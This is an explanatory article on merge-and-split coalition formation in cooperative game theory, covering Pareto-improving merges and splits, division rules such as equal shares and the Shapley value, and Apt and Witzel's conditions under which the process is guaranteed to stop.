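# Merge-and-split coalition formation: Pareto-improving partitions, stability and convergence

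## What are merges and splits of coalitions?

In cooperative game theory, coalition formation is the process by which players sort themselves into groups that act together. The merge-and-split model has two operations. A merge joins two or more groups into one, and a split breaks one group into several. Players merge or split only when they prefer the new grouping to the old one, and the process stops when no merge or split that they prefer remains. Researchers can use the model to study which groups self-interested players form and how well those groups serve them.

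Apt and Radzik (2006), in *Stable partitions in coalitional games*, illustrate merges and splits with stores that share delivery contracts. Each store belongs to a chain, and each chain has a contract with one transport company that delivers to all its stores. Some stores might do better to leave this arrangement and share a contract with other stores in the same city. Suppose two chains each have one store in Paris and one in Lyon, and stores on the same contract share its cost equally. A contract costs 10 for a single store, 16 for two stores in the same city, and 22 for two stores in different cities. Under the chain contracts, every store pays 11. If both chains replace their contracts with single-store contracts, which takes two splits, every store pays 10. If the Paris stores then sign a joint contract and the Lyon stores do the same, which takes two merges, every store pays 8.

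### Players, coalitions and payoffs

A *player* is anyone who takes part in the game, such as a store, a firm or a country. With n players, it is usual to number them from 1 to n and to write N for the set of all of them. A *coalition* is any non-empty set of players who act together. A single player counts as a coalition, and so does the whole of N, which game theorists call the grand coalition. A *partition*, or coalition structure, divides all the players into coalitions so that each player is in exactly one. Three players have five partitions:

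- {1}, {2}, {3}
- {1,2}, {3}
- {1,3}, {2}
- {2,3}, {1}
- {1,2,3}

The coalitions {1,2} and {2,3} can never appear in the same partition, because player 2 would be in both.

The *coalition value* v(S) is the total payoff that coalition S can secure for its members, and the empty set has value 0. In a three-player game from *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Dreze, 1974), each player is worth 0 alone, any two are worth 8 together, and all three are worth 9.

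A coalition's value does not determine how much each member gets. *Transferable utility* is the assumption that a coalition can divide its value among its members in any way, as people can divide money. For example, two players with a joint value of 8 may take 4 each, or 7 and 1. Where utility is not transferable, payoffs go directly to individuals. UPC's *Cooperative Game Theory* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, introduces the subject with this distinction.

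A *division rule* fixes each member's share. The simplest is equal shares, which gives every member of S the amount v(S)/|S|, where |S| is the number of members. In Aumann and Dreze's game, this means 4 each for a pair and 3 each for the grand coalition. The Shapley value, another common rule, gives each player the average of what they add to the coalition over all the orders in which the members could join. Suppose player 1 is worth 1 alone, player 2 is worth 3 alone, and together they are worth 6. Equal shares give them 3 each. Under the Shapley value, player 1 gets 2, the average of 1 (joining first) and 3 (joining second), and player 2 gets 4, the average of 3 and 5.

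The choice of rule matters because partitions with the same coalition values can give players very different payoffs. *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007) gives a four-player game in which every coalition is worth 6. The partitions {{1}, {2,3,4}} and {{1,2}, {3,4}} each contain two coalitions, so their coalition values are identical. If each coalition divides its value equally, the players receive 6, 2, 2 and 2 in the first partition and 3 each in the second.

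A game is *superadditive* if merging coalitions never lowers their total value, that is, if v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) for every two coalitions S and T with no member in common. The game with values 0, 8 and 9 is superadditive because a pair and a single player are worth 8 apart and 9 together, and two single players are worth 0 apart and 8 together. Aumann and Dreze explain that a game can fail to be superadditive, even though the members of a large coalition could seemingly carry on as before, because acting together may be costly or illegal, or may change how people behave. In their example, two independent farmers merge their farms and share the proceeds. Each may then work with less care, and output may fall despite a better division of labour. If each farmer made 10 alone and the merged farm made 18, the game would not be superadditive.

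In some settings, people care about who is in their coalition. *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980) studies individuals whose utility depends both on what they consume and on the coalition they belong to. In the simpler setting of a *hedonic game*, each player just ranks the coalitions he or she could belong to, regardless of how everyone else is grouped. For example, player 1 might score {1,2} at 3, {1,2,3} at 2, staying alone at 1 and {1,3} at 0, where only the order of the scores matters. A game with coalition values becomes a hedonic game once it has a division rule, such as equal shares, because each coalition then gives each member a definite payoff. With equal shares in Aumann and Dreze's game, player 1 ranks both pairs (4) first, then the grand coalition (3), then being alone (0).

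### The two rules

The rules also need a way to tell whether a new grouping is better than the old one. Apt and Witzel call this a *comparison relation* and write it ▷. If A and B are two ways of dividing the same set of players into coalitions, A ▷ B means that A is preferred to B. Let T₁, …, Tₖ be two or more coalitions with no members in common, and let P be the other coalitions in the partition.

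A **merge** transforms {T₁, …, Tₖ} ∪ P into {T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ} ∪ P, provided that {T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ} ▷ {T₁, …, Tₖ}.

A **split** changes the partition {T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ} ∪ P into {T₁, …, Tₖ} ∪ P, provided that {T₁, …, Tₖ} ▷ {T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ}.

Several coalitions may merge if their union is preferred to the separate coalitions, and a coalition may split into several parts if the parts are preferred to the whole. P is the same on both sides of each arrow.

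The meaning of "preferred" is deliberately left open. Apt and Radzik used total value, so a merge goes ahead when v(T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ) > v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ) and a split when the inequality is reversed. Apt and Witzel also allow tests on individual payoffs, among them the Pareto order, under which a step must make at least one of the players involved better off and none worse off. Both tests are strict, so if a merge would leave every payoff unchanged, neither the merge nor the split that would undo it can take place.

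Under either test, no coalition can split in a superadditive game, because every coalition is worth at least as much as its parts combined. This directly rules out a split that raises the total value of the players involved. It also rules out a split that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off, since that would raise their total too.

The rules let more than two coalitions merge at once, which can be essential. Suppose three players are worth 0 alone, 0 in any pair, and 3 all together. No two of them gain by merging, so a process limited to pairwise merges would never start, but merging all three at once takes each player from 0 to 1 under equal shares. The rules also let a coalition split into more than two parts at once, which can be essential too. Suppose instead that the three players are worth 1 each alone, 0 in any pair, and 2 all together. Splitting the grand coalition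 into a pair and a single player lowers the total from 2 to 1, while splitting it into three single players raises it to 3.

The rules do not allow a player to move directly from one coalition to another. Instead, the old coalition can split and the player can then merge with the new one, or the two coalitions can merge and then split along different lines. Each step has to pass the test separately.

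The test for a merge or split is local, meaning that it compares only the coalitions involved, before and after the change. If players 1 and 2 merge in a game with a hundred players, the test compares their two payoffs before the merge with their two payoffs after it, however the other ninety-eight are arranged.

This is harmless as long as neither a coalition's value nor its members' shares depend on how outsiders group themselves. Writing the value as v(S) assumes the first condition, since v(S) is the same however outsiders are grouped. Two firms that merge may well change their rivals' profits, and such effects, called externalities, need a richer model. Whether the second condition holds depends on the division rule. It holds for equal shares and for the Shapley value in the form that Aumann and Dreze derived for games with a given partition, because they proved that each coalition's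 shares can then be computed from the values of that coalition and its subsets alone.

The nucleolus, a division rule that makes the strongest complaint of any possible coalition as small as it can be, behaves differently because the shares inside a coalition can depend on players outside it. Aumann and Dreze give an example with four voters, where players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each and player 4 has two. Any coalition with at least three votes is worth 1, and the partition is {1}, {2,3,4}. If player 1 did not exist, players 2 and 3 could achieve nothing without player 4, and the nucleolus would give player 4 everything. But players 2 and 3 could also win with player 1, so the nucleolus gives them a quarter each and player 4 a half. What they could gain by joining player 1 depends on how much they would have to pay player 1. Under such a rule, a merge among outsiders that changed the outsiders'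 payoffs could also change the shares inside a coalition that took no part in the merge.

### A worked example with four players

Apt and Radzik constructed a four-player game in which the coalition {1,2} is worth 3 and every other coalition is worth its number of members. Players 1 and 2 therefore produce an extra unit as a pair, but lose it if anyone else joins. The game is not superadditive, because {1,2} and {3,4} are worth 3 + 2 = 5 separately and only 4 together.

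With equal shares, players 1 and 2 receive 1.5 each when they form a pair, and members of every other coalition receive 1 each. The table shows one merge that starts with everyone alone and one split that starts with everyone together.

| Step | Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
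| After the merge | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Before the split | {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| After the split | {1,2}, {3,4} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the merge, T₁ is {1}, T₂ is {2}, and P consists of {3} and {4}. The merge passes the test because it raises the payoffs of players 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.5 each. The test does not use the payoffs of players 3 and 4, which stay at 1. When all four players are alone, eleven merges are possible: six of two players, four of three, and one of all four. Only the merge of {1} and {2} passes, since each of the others leaves everyone at 1.

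In the split, all four players belong to the coalition that breaks up, so all four payoffs count. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 rise from 1 to 1.5, and those of players 3 and 4 stay at 1. The split therefore passes the Pareto test, and it also passes on total value, which rises from 4 to 5. One other split of the grand coalition, into {1,2}, {3} and {4}, would also pass both tests, because players 3 and 4 are worth a total of 2 together or apart.

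### From fixed partitions to merges and splits

Early work on partitions in cooperative games took the partition as given. Aumann and Dreze studied how each coalition in a fixed partition would divide its value, with no payments between coalitions. They pictured the players going to business lunches in separate groups, where each group bargains on the assumption that the whole partition will form. They acknowledged that this picture does not explain why those groups would form.

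They did offer some reasons why players might end up in separate groups. The simplest is that the game may not be superadditive. Another, which they owed to the mathematician Michael Maschler, applies even to superadditive games, such as the one with values 0, 8 and 9. If players 1 and 2 happen to be at lunch without player 3, they will probably form a pair and take 4 each. Inviting player 3 would add 1 to the total, but would presumably leave everyone with 3. Players 1 and 2 would not even risk inviting player 3 with an offer of ½, because any outcome is possible once a third person joins the negotiation.

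In *On Coalition Formation*, Shenoy (1979) made the choice of partition the main question. He observed that payoffs depend on which coalitions form, and that which coalitions form depends on the payoffs available in them. In his model, a rule fixes the likely payoffs in every partition, and one partition *dominates* another if it contains a coalition whose members all do better than they would in the other. The same three-player game shows how this differs from a split. With equal shares, the partition {1,2}, {3} dominates the grand coalition because players 1 and 2 rise from 3 to 4. Player 3 falls from 3 to 0, but that loss does not affect domination. As a split, the same change fails the total-value test because the total drops from 9 to 8, and it fails the Pareto test because player 3 takes part and loses.

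Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983) also starts with what each player gets in each partition, then defines several kinds of stability. Abe's *Stable Coalition Structures* (2019) describes this approach as treating the partition as the result of repeated splitting and merging.

Apt and Radzik turned merging and splitting into explicit rules, used total value to test each change, and studied which partitions the rules could reach from any starting point. Apt and Witzel then replaced total value with the general relation ▷ and described coalition formation using only these two rules. They drew partly on the theory of abstract reduction systems in computer science, which studies when applying simple rules repeatedly leads to the same result regardless of order. Their results require only a few properties of ▷, not coalition values, so the rules also apply to hedonic games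 and to economies in which coalition members trade goods with one another.

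## Why can every step be required to leave no one worse off?

A merge or split changes the payoffs of the players who take part in it. The *Pareto order* compares these payoffs before and after the step, player by player. Let y be the list of the participants' current payoffs and x the list of their payoffs after the step. Then x is better than y in the Pareto order if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every participant i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one of them.

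For example, a step that takes two players from (3, 3) to (5, 3) passes the test. A step from (3, 3) to (10, 2.9) fails because the second player loses, however much the first gains. Some pairs of lists can't be ranked. Neither (3, 3) nor (2, 5) is better than the other, so a step in either direction fails. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (Bacci, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2015) describes the Pareto order as a popular test for merges and splits.

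### Why give every participant a veto?

The test in effect gives every participant a veto. A step that passes harms none of them, so no one has to force a player to accept it. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a reference article on welfare economics, similarly argues that a reform would get unanimous support if it actually left everyone at least as well off, and some people better off.

If there are no externalities, the veto also ensures that no player's payoff falls at any point in the process. Players who take part in a step do not lose by it, and the others' payoffs stay the same. A player who starts alone with v({i}) therefore ends with at least v({i}), a property game theorists call individual rationality.

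Another advantage is that the Pareto order does not require weighing one player's gain against another's loss. The tutorial *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) recommends the total-value test mainly for games with transferable utility, but recommends the Pareto order whether or not utility is transferable. In an example from Bacci and colleagues, monitoring stations pool their observations to detect a radio transmitter. Each station's payoff is its coalition's probability of detection minus a penalty for false alarms, and it cannot transfer any of this payoff to another station.

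Zhu and Han (2026), in *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation*, study a process in which no player has a veto. Two coalitions merge whenever this raises their total value, and a coalition isolates any member with a negative Shapley value. Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 3 each alone and 6 together. Player 3 is worth 0 alone, any pair that includes player 3 is also worth 0, and all three players together are worth 7. In the grand coalition, the Shapley value gives about 3.83 each to players 1 and 2 and about −0.67 to player 3. Zhu and Han's rule isolates player 3, who rises to 0, while players 1 and 2 fall to 3 each, so they would have vetoed this split under the Pareto test.

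### When can a merge benefit everyone?

Within a partition, the payoffs of each coalition's members add up to exactly that coalition's value. Aumann and Dreze called this condition relative efficiency. It means that no money moves between coalitions.

Suppose coalitions T₁, …, Tₖ merge into S. If the merge makes some members better off and none worse off, the sum of their payoffs must rise, so v(S) must be greater than v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ). With transferable utility, the converse also holds. The *surplus* is the amount that the merge adds:

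Δ = v(S) − [v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ)].

If Δ is positive, the new coalition can give each member the old payoff plus a positive share of the surplus:

xᵢ = yᵢ + sᵢΔ, where every sᵢ is greater than 0 and the shares sᵢ add up to 1.

These payoffs add up to v(S), so they are feasible, and every member gains. With transferable utility, a merge can therefore be better for everyone exactly when it raises total value.

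*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) uses this surplus-sharing formula in a model where players, such as countries linking their carbon markets, repeatedly sign and cancel binding agreements. Heitzig proves that if full cooperation gives the highest total payoff, then merging all existing coalitions at once raises every player's payoff per period, from any state of the process. The proof works for any positive shares, including shares proportional to players' fixed bargaining weights.

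In a two-player example, player 1 is worth 4 alone, player 2 is worth 1 alone, and together they are worth 6. The surplus from merging is 6 − (4 + 1) = 1. The table shows three ways to divide the 6.

| Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | 4 | 1 | – |
| Equal shares of the whole value | 3 | 3 | Player 1 refuses |
| Equal shares of the surplus | 4.5 | 1.5 | Both accept |
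| Surplus shared in proportion to stand-alone values | 4.8 | 1.2 | Both accept |

Sharing the whole value equally fails the Pareto test, even though the merge creates value, because player 1 would lose 1. Any division that gives player 1 between 4 and 5 passes, so the players can still bargain within that range.

In *A Distributed Merge and Split Algorithm for Fair Cooperation in Wireless Networks*, Saad, Han and colleagues (2008) proposed both ways of sharing the surplus for mobile users who transmit data together. They suggested the proportional version because a user with a good channel might not want to cooperate with a user with a bad one if they split the surplus equally. Such a user would be demanding more than the Pareto test guarantees, since 4.5 is already better than 4.

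Saad and colleagues measured each player's gain from the stand-alone value v({i}), even if the player already belonged to a larger coalition. This can make a later merge fail. In Aumann and Dreze's game, coalitions of one, two and three players are worth 0, 8 and 9. Suppose players 1 and 2 have formed a pair and receive 4 each. If player 3 joins and all three split the surplus over their stand-alone values equally, each gets 3, so players 1 and 2 refuse. If they instead split only the surplus of 1 that this merge creates, everyone gains, with players 1 and 2 getting 4⅓ each and player 3 getting ⅓.

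This makes payoffs depend on the order of the merges. If players 2 and 3 had formed the first pair, player 1 would be the one with ⅓, and if all three had merged at once, each would have 3. The players therefore have to keep track of their current payoffs as well as the partition. The formula also assumes that they treat these payoffs as settled when they negotiate the next merge. Aumann and Dreze's two lunch partners, who would not risk inviting player 3, did not treat theirs as settled.

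Limits on payments can also prevent a merge that would raise total value. Suppose players 1 and 2 are again worth 4 and 1 alone and 6 together, but player 1 directly receives only 1 of the 6 and player 2 receives 5. Player 2 must then pay player 1 at least 3. If player 2 can pay no more than 2, player 1 gets at most 3 and refuses to merge. Heitzig points out that with such a cap, the merge of all coalitions may no longer benefit everyone, and the process can stop before full cooperation.

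### Why are splits harder than merges?

After a merge, all the participants share one budget. After a split, each part has its own. Suppose coalition S splits into T₁, …, Tₖ, and let y again be the list of current payoffs. The members of a part Tⱼ can all keep their current payoffs only if the part is worth at least the sum of those payoffs. The split can therefore pass the Pareto test exactly when

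v(Tⱼ) ≥ the sum of yᵢ over the members of Tⱼ, for every part Tⱼ, with a strict inequality for at least one part.

If a part is worth less than the sum of its members' old payoffs, at least one of them must lose. If every part is worth at least that sum, the members of each part can all receive their old payoffs and divide whatever is left over.

Adding up the inequalities shows that such a split always raises total value. But a split that raises total value may still fail the test, because extra value in one part cannot cover a shortfall in another. With transferable utility, a split therefore has to meet a separate condition for each part, whereas a merge has to meet only a single condition on the total.

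Suppose player 1 is again worth 4 alone and player 2 is worth 1 alone, but together they are worth only 3. They form a coalition and receive 1.5 each. A split would raise total value from 3 to 5 and player 1's payoff from 1.5 to 4, but player 2's payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1, so player 2 refuses.

The split could go ahead if player 1 could pay player 2 afterwards, for example as an exit fee. A payment of t would leave the players with 4 − t and 1 + t, and the split would pass for any t between 0.5 and 2.5. A payment of 1.5 would give them 2.5 each, dividing the surplus of 2 equally. But relative efficiency rules out such a payment because it would cross the new boundary between {1} and {2}.

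Whether a split passes also depends on how the coalition currently divides its value. At (1.5, 1.5), player 2 blocks the split because it receives more in the coalition than it can earn alone. If the players received 2 and 1 instead, player 2 would lose nothing by separating, and the split would pass without any payment. Saad and colleagues equally divide the coalition's gain or loss relative to the players' stand-alone values. Under that rule, the two players would share the loss of 2 and receive 3 and 0, so both would gain by separating.

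A veto over splits may also need outside enforcement. In the example, player 1 earns 1.5 in the coalition and could earn 4 by leaving, so player 2's refusal only matters if something stops player 1 from doing so. Heitzig observes that an agreement usually needs everyone's consent to begin but only one party's decision to end. The Paris Agreement, for instance, allows any party to withdraw. According to Heitzig, requiring unanimous consent to end an agreement in effect assumes an external mechanism, such as a supranational court or a contract backed by collateral.

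The Pareto test therefore fits merges among self-interested players better than splits. Players can refuse to join a coalition without outside help, but they may be unable to stop others from leaving. If player 1 leaves anyway, total value rises to 5, but player 2's payoff falls to 1, so players are no longer guaranteed that their payoffs won't fall.

### Coalition values and individual payoffs

The Pareto order compares individual players' payoffs, while other tests compare the values of coalitions and ignore how members divide them. Apt and Witzel studied when the two approaches agree. They assumed a division rule under which each member's share depends only on the game and the coalition, and the shares add up to the coalition's value.

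The approaches agree on total value because the players' payoffs add up to the same number as the coalitions' values, whatever the division rule. The merge that raises total value from 5 to 6 therefore passes the total-value test whether the players divide the 6 as (3, 3) or as (4.5, 1.5), although player 1 would accept only the second division.

For other tests, Apt and Witzel proved that the approaches are not equivalent in general. In one of their examples, two players are worth 1 each alone and 2 together. The Nash order, which multiplies numbers instead of adding them, ranks the merged coalition higher when applied to coalition values, since 2 is greater than 1 × 1. But any division rule that ignores the players' names gives each player 1 both before and after the merge, so no comparison of payoffs can reproduce this ranking.

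The opposite problem arises in their four-player game where every coalition is worth 6. A test on coalition values cannot rank {{1}, {2,3,4}} against {{1,2}, {3,4}}. With equal shares, the Nash order on payoffs ranks the two pairs higher, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 is greater than 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48. The Pareto order ranks neither partition above the other, because switching to the pairs would cut player 1's payoff from 6 to 3 and raise everyone else's from 2 to 3.

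The Pareto order compares each player's payoff in two partitions, which is possible because every partition of n players gives n payoffs. Coalition values can't be compared this way, because every merge or split changes the number of values and leaves no one-to-one match. To apply the Pareto test, the players therefore need both the value of each coalition and a division rule or an agreement on how to share it.

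### Does the veto protect the starting point?

The main objection to the veto is that it favours the current partition, since any one participant involved in a change can block it. The current payoffs may be unfair, or may just reflect who happened to meet first.

Suppose three players are each worth 0 alone. Players 1 and 2 are worth 2 together, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, players 2 and 3 are worth 0, and all three are worth 3. If players 1 and 3 meet first, they form a pair worth 5 and the process stops. If players 1 and 2 meet first, they form a pair and take 1 each. Player 3 then joins them, and they share the surplus of 1 equally, which brings the payoffs to 1⅓, 1⅓ and ⅓. Splitting into {1,3} and {2} would now raise total value from 3 to 5, but player 2 would fall from 1⅓ to 0 and so vetoes the split. Neither merge left anyone worse off, but together they led to a partition from which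 the players cannot reach the best one.

Individual preferences can also conflict with total value when payoffs are not transferable. In Bacci and colleagues' example with seven monitoring stations, a central planner would place station 4 with stations 3 and 5, where its payoff is 0.9859. Station 4 prefers to join stations 1, 2 and 6, where its payoff is 0.9957. The other stations cannot transfer any of their payoffs to it in return for accepting the planner's partition.

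One alternative is the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Feldman notes that Hicks himself did not recommend that winners always pay compensation. With transferable utility, the total-value test works much like this criterion. It would approve the split in the two-player example, because player 1 gains 2.5 and could cover player 2's loss of 0.5. But player 2 has no reason to agree to the split in return for a payment that might never be made.

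In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that unanimity's special role follows strictly from individualistic assumptions. Their example of a common oil pool starts by assuming that property rights are distributed among many owners.

One reply to the objection is that the winners can pay the losers for their consent. In the three-player example, players 1 and 3 currently receive 1⅔ between them and would have 5 after the split. They could pay player 2 the missing 1⅓ and still gain 2. With unrestricted payments between coalitions, every split that raises total value could pass the Pareto test this way. The efficient split fails only because player 2 has a veto and such payments are banned.

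But bargaining over the payment can take time and effort. Player 2 could hold out for almost all of the gain, up to 3⅓. Buchanan and Tullock accept in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that such decision costs are a reason to relax the rule of unanimity. They write that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered.

Players can reduce these losses by agreeing in advance to give up the veto. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Vanberg argues that people who join a firm or sports club have self-interested reasons to accept a constitution that allows some later changes without unanimous approval. Suppose the three players had to choose a rule before learning their roles, and each was equally likely to get any role. A rule that always led to the best partition would give each an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with only 1 from the sequence of merges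 that ends in the grand coalition. All three would have reason to give up the veto, even though one would later lose by it. A player who already knew they would be player 2 would not agree without compensation.

Compensating players does not remove any unfairness in the starting payoffs. Player 2's claim to 1⅓ comes from having met player 1 before player 3 did, and any payment that secures player 2's consent has to preserve that advantage.

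## Which acceptance rules guarantee that the process stops?

A finite group of players has finitely many partitions (15 for four players, 52 for five), so an endless sequence of merges and splits would have to revisit one. Whether this can happen depends on the comparison relation ▷, the test that each step must pass.

Some acceptance rules let the process loop forever. Suppose two players are worth 1 each alone and 2 together, and a step is allowed whenever it does not lower total value. The players can then merge and split endlessly. Requiring a strict improvement prevents this loop but not longer ones.

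### Apt and Witzel's conditions

Apt and Witzel identified properties of ▷ that rule out loops of any length. Let A and B be two ways of dividing one set of players, and let C and D be two ways of dividing another set, with no player in both sets. Apt and Witzel require four properties:

- **Irreflexivity:** A ▷ A never holds.
- **Transitivity:** if one division is preferred to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is preferred to the third.
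- **Monotonicity m1:** if A ▷ B and C ▷ D, then A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ D.
- **Monotonicity m2:** if A ▷ B, then A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ C.

Under m2, an improvement for some players is still an improvement when the comparison also includes players whose coalitions stay the same. In Apt and Radzik's four-player game, for example, merging players 1 and 2 raises their total value from 2 to 3. Including players 3 and 4 adds 2 to the total both before and after the merge, so the total still rises by 1.

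Under m1, if two separate groups both improve, the combined change is an improvement for the two groups together. Any transitive relation that satisfies m2 also satisfies m1. If A ▷ B and C ▷ D, then m2 gives A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ C and B ∪ C ▷ B ∪ D, so A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ D by transitivity.

### Why the process must stop

Let P₀, P₁, P₂, … be the partitions that a process passes through. Each step replaces some coalitions B with new coalitions A, where A ▷ B, and leaves the other coalitions C alone. By m2, A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ C, so each new partition as a whole is preferred to the one before it:

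P₁ ▷ P₀, P₂ ▷ P₁, P₃ ▷ P₂, and so on.

Suppose some partition appeared twice, first as Pₛ and later as Pₜ. Then Pₜ ▷ Pₛ by transitivity, which contradicts irreflexivity because Pₜ and Pₛ are the same partition. Each partition therefore appears at most once, and since there are only finitely many, the process must end. It ends at a *merge-and-split-proof* partition, to which no permitted merge or split applies.

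The proof works for any starting partition and any order of steps. It gives no useful limit on the number of steps, which can be very large.

The termination argument assumes that ▷ compares only partitions. When players share the surplus of each merge as it happens, their payoffs also depend on the order of the merges. If each coalition's payoffs add up to its value, the process still cannot return to an earlier partition, even with new payoffs, because every step that passes the Pareto test raises total value, which depends only on the partition.

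### Which rules meet the conditions?

The table covers the main rules that Apt and Witzel considered. The Pareto and majority rules compare players' payoffs, and the others compare the values of the coalitions involved.

| A step needs | Transitive | m1 | m2 | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher total value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A higher product of values, all values positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
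| A higher product of values, some values 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A better list of values, compared from the highest down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Pareto improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A higher highest value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A higher lowest value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A higher average value | Yes | No | No | No |
| More winners than losers | No | Yes | Yes | No |

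If a merge or split raises the total value of the coalitions involved, it also raises the total value of the whole partition, because including the other coalitions adds the same number to both sides of the comparison. Apt and Radzik prove that their process stops by observing that every step raises total value. Their proof also covers games in which some coalitions have negative values.

The Pareto order passes because a step leaves outsiders' payoffs unchanged. Including them in the comparison creates no new winners or losers.

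The Nash order, which multiplies the values, satisfies m2 if every value is positive, because including outsiders multiplies both products by the same positive number. Apt and Witzel exclude negative values, since two of them would have a positive product, but they allow values of 0, and then m2 can fail. For example, a coalition worth 2 beats two coalitions worth 1 each, but if an outside coalition is worth 0, both products become 0 and neither partition is better.

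The Nash order on coalition values also depends on the unit of measurement. In units a third as large, the same two coalitions would be worth 3 each separately and 6 together, so they would split instead of merging, because 3 × 3 is greater than 6. The process stops with either unit, but at different partitions.

Apt and Witzel's *leximin* order sorts each list of values from highest to lowest and compares the two lists at the first place where they differ. If the shorter list matches the start of the longer one, the longer list ranks higher. For example, (3, 1) ranks above (2, 2, 2) because 3 is greater than 2, and above (3) because it is longer.

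Apt and Witzel show that this order satisfies m1 and m2 by turning each list into a single number whose digits count how often each value occurs. If the possible values are 3, 2 and 1, the list (3, 1) becomes 0.101 and (2, 2, 2) becomes 0.030. An outside coalition worth 2 adds 0.010 to both, giving 0.111 and 0.040, so the order stays the same. They choose a base large enough that no digit carries into the next.

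Apt and Witzel's leximin order starts with the highest number, whereas the usual leximin order starts with the lowest to protect the worst-off. Their version would let two coalitions worth 5 each merge into one worth only 6, since 6 is greater than 5. The usual version also passes when it compares payoffs, because both lists then have one number per participant. The smallest number that occurs more often in one list than in the other decides the comparison, and adding the same payoffs to both lists does not change that number.

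### How the average rule can run forever

Suppose a step goes ahead if it raises the average value of the coalitions involved. Apt and Witzel use an example that needs at least eight players to show that this rule fails m1. Four coalitions worth 2 each merge into one worth 3, and a separate coalition worth 0 splits into four worth 1 each. Both steps raise the average of the coalitions involved, but the average for the whole partition falls from 8/5 to 7/5 because the group with the lower values now contains most of the coalitions.

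The rule also fails m2. Merging four coalitions worth 2 each into one worth 3 raises the average from 2 to 3, but if the comparison includes an outside coalition worth 0, the same merge lowers the average from 1.6 to 1.5.

A three-player game shows that this can keep the process going forever. Players 1 and 2 are worth 12 each alone, and player 3 is worth 0 alone. Players 1 and 2 are worth 13 together, and all three are worth 7. If everyone starts alone, three steps lead back to the start:

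1. Players 1 and 2 merge, raising their average from 12 to 13.
2. Player 3 joins them, raising the average from 6.5 to 7.
3. All three separate, raising the average from 7 to 8.

Every step is a strict improvement by the average rule, and the rule is transitive. The loop is still possible because each step averages over a different number of coalitions. Averaging over players instead would prevent the loop, because a step doesn't change the number of players, so a higher average means a higher total.

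### Why is a majority not enough?

The majority rule approves a step if more participants gain than lose. Including outsiders changes neither number, so the rule satisfies m1 and m2. But Apt and Witzel show that it is not transitive, using three lists of payoffs for three players:

- (2, 3, 0) beats (1, 2, 2), because players 1 and 2 are better off.
- (1, 2, 2) beats (3, 1, 1), because players 2 and 3 are better off.
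- (3, 1, 1) beats (2, 3, 0), because players 1 and 3 are better off.

If we add a fourth player who receives 1 in every partition, merges and splits can follow this cycle. Each player's payoff in the table depends only on that player's own coalition.

| Step | New partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
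| Players 1, 2 and 3 merge | {1,2,3}, {4} | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Player 3 |
| Player 4 joins | {1,2,3,4} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Player 2 |
| All separate | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Player 1 |

Two players gain and one loses at every step, but the last step restores the original partition. The total value is always 6, so each vote only redistributes it. Each of the first three players gains 1 twice and loses 2 once.

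Requiring a larger majority does not guarantee that the process stops. Take ten voters and eight other players whose payoffs never change. Everyone starts alone. The ten voters merge, the other eight join one at a time, and then everyone separates. All ten voters take part in each of these ten steps. Suppose a different voter loses 9 at each step while the other nine voters gain 1 each. Each step has the support of nine of the ten voters, but after ten steps each voter has gained 9 and lost 9, and the steps can repeat. With more players, the same construction produces a cycle under any required majority short of unanimity.

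A similar result holds for processes in which one player at a time moves to another coalition. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, describe a family of rules that let other players vote on such moves. The player who moves must gain, a fixed share of the old coalition must favour the departure, and a fixed share of the new coalition must favour the arrival. Indifferent members do not count.

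If both shares are zero, players can move as they like, and the process may never stop, even with only two players. Suppose player 1 prefers to be with player 2, but player 2 prefers to be alone. Player 1 joins player 2, player 2 leaves, and player 1 joins again. This repeats forever because no partition of this game is stable.

Zech and Bullinger compare several established rules, including ones that require a majority in the old coalition, the new coalition or both. Of these, only unanimous consent in both coalitions guarantees that a stable partition exists in every game, and it also guarantees that the process reaches one. A move under this rule benefits the player who moves and harms nobody, so it is a Pareto improvement for the whole partition, and the proof for merges and splits applies unchanged.

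### Rules that stop without meeting the conditions

Apt and Witzel's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The process also stops under a rule that approves a step if it raises the highest value among the coalitions involved, even though this rule violates m2. Under the rule, a coalition worth 2 is better than one worth 1, but if an outside coalition worth 3 is included in both cases, the highest value is 3 either way.

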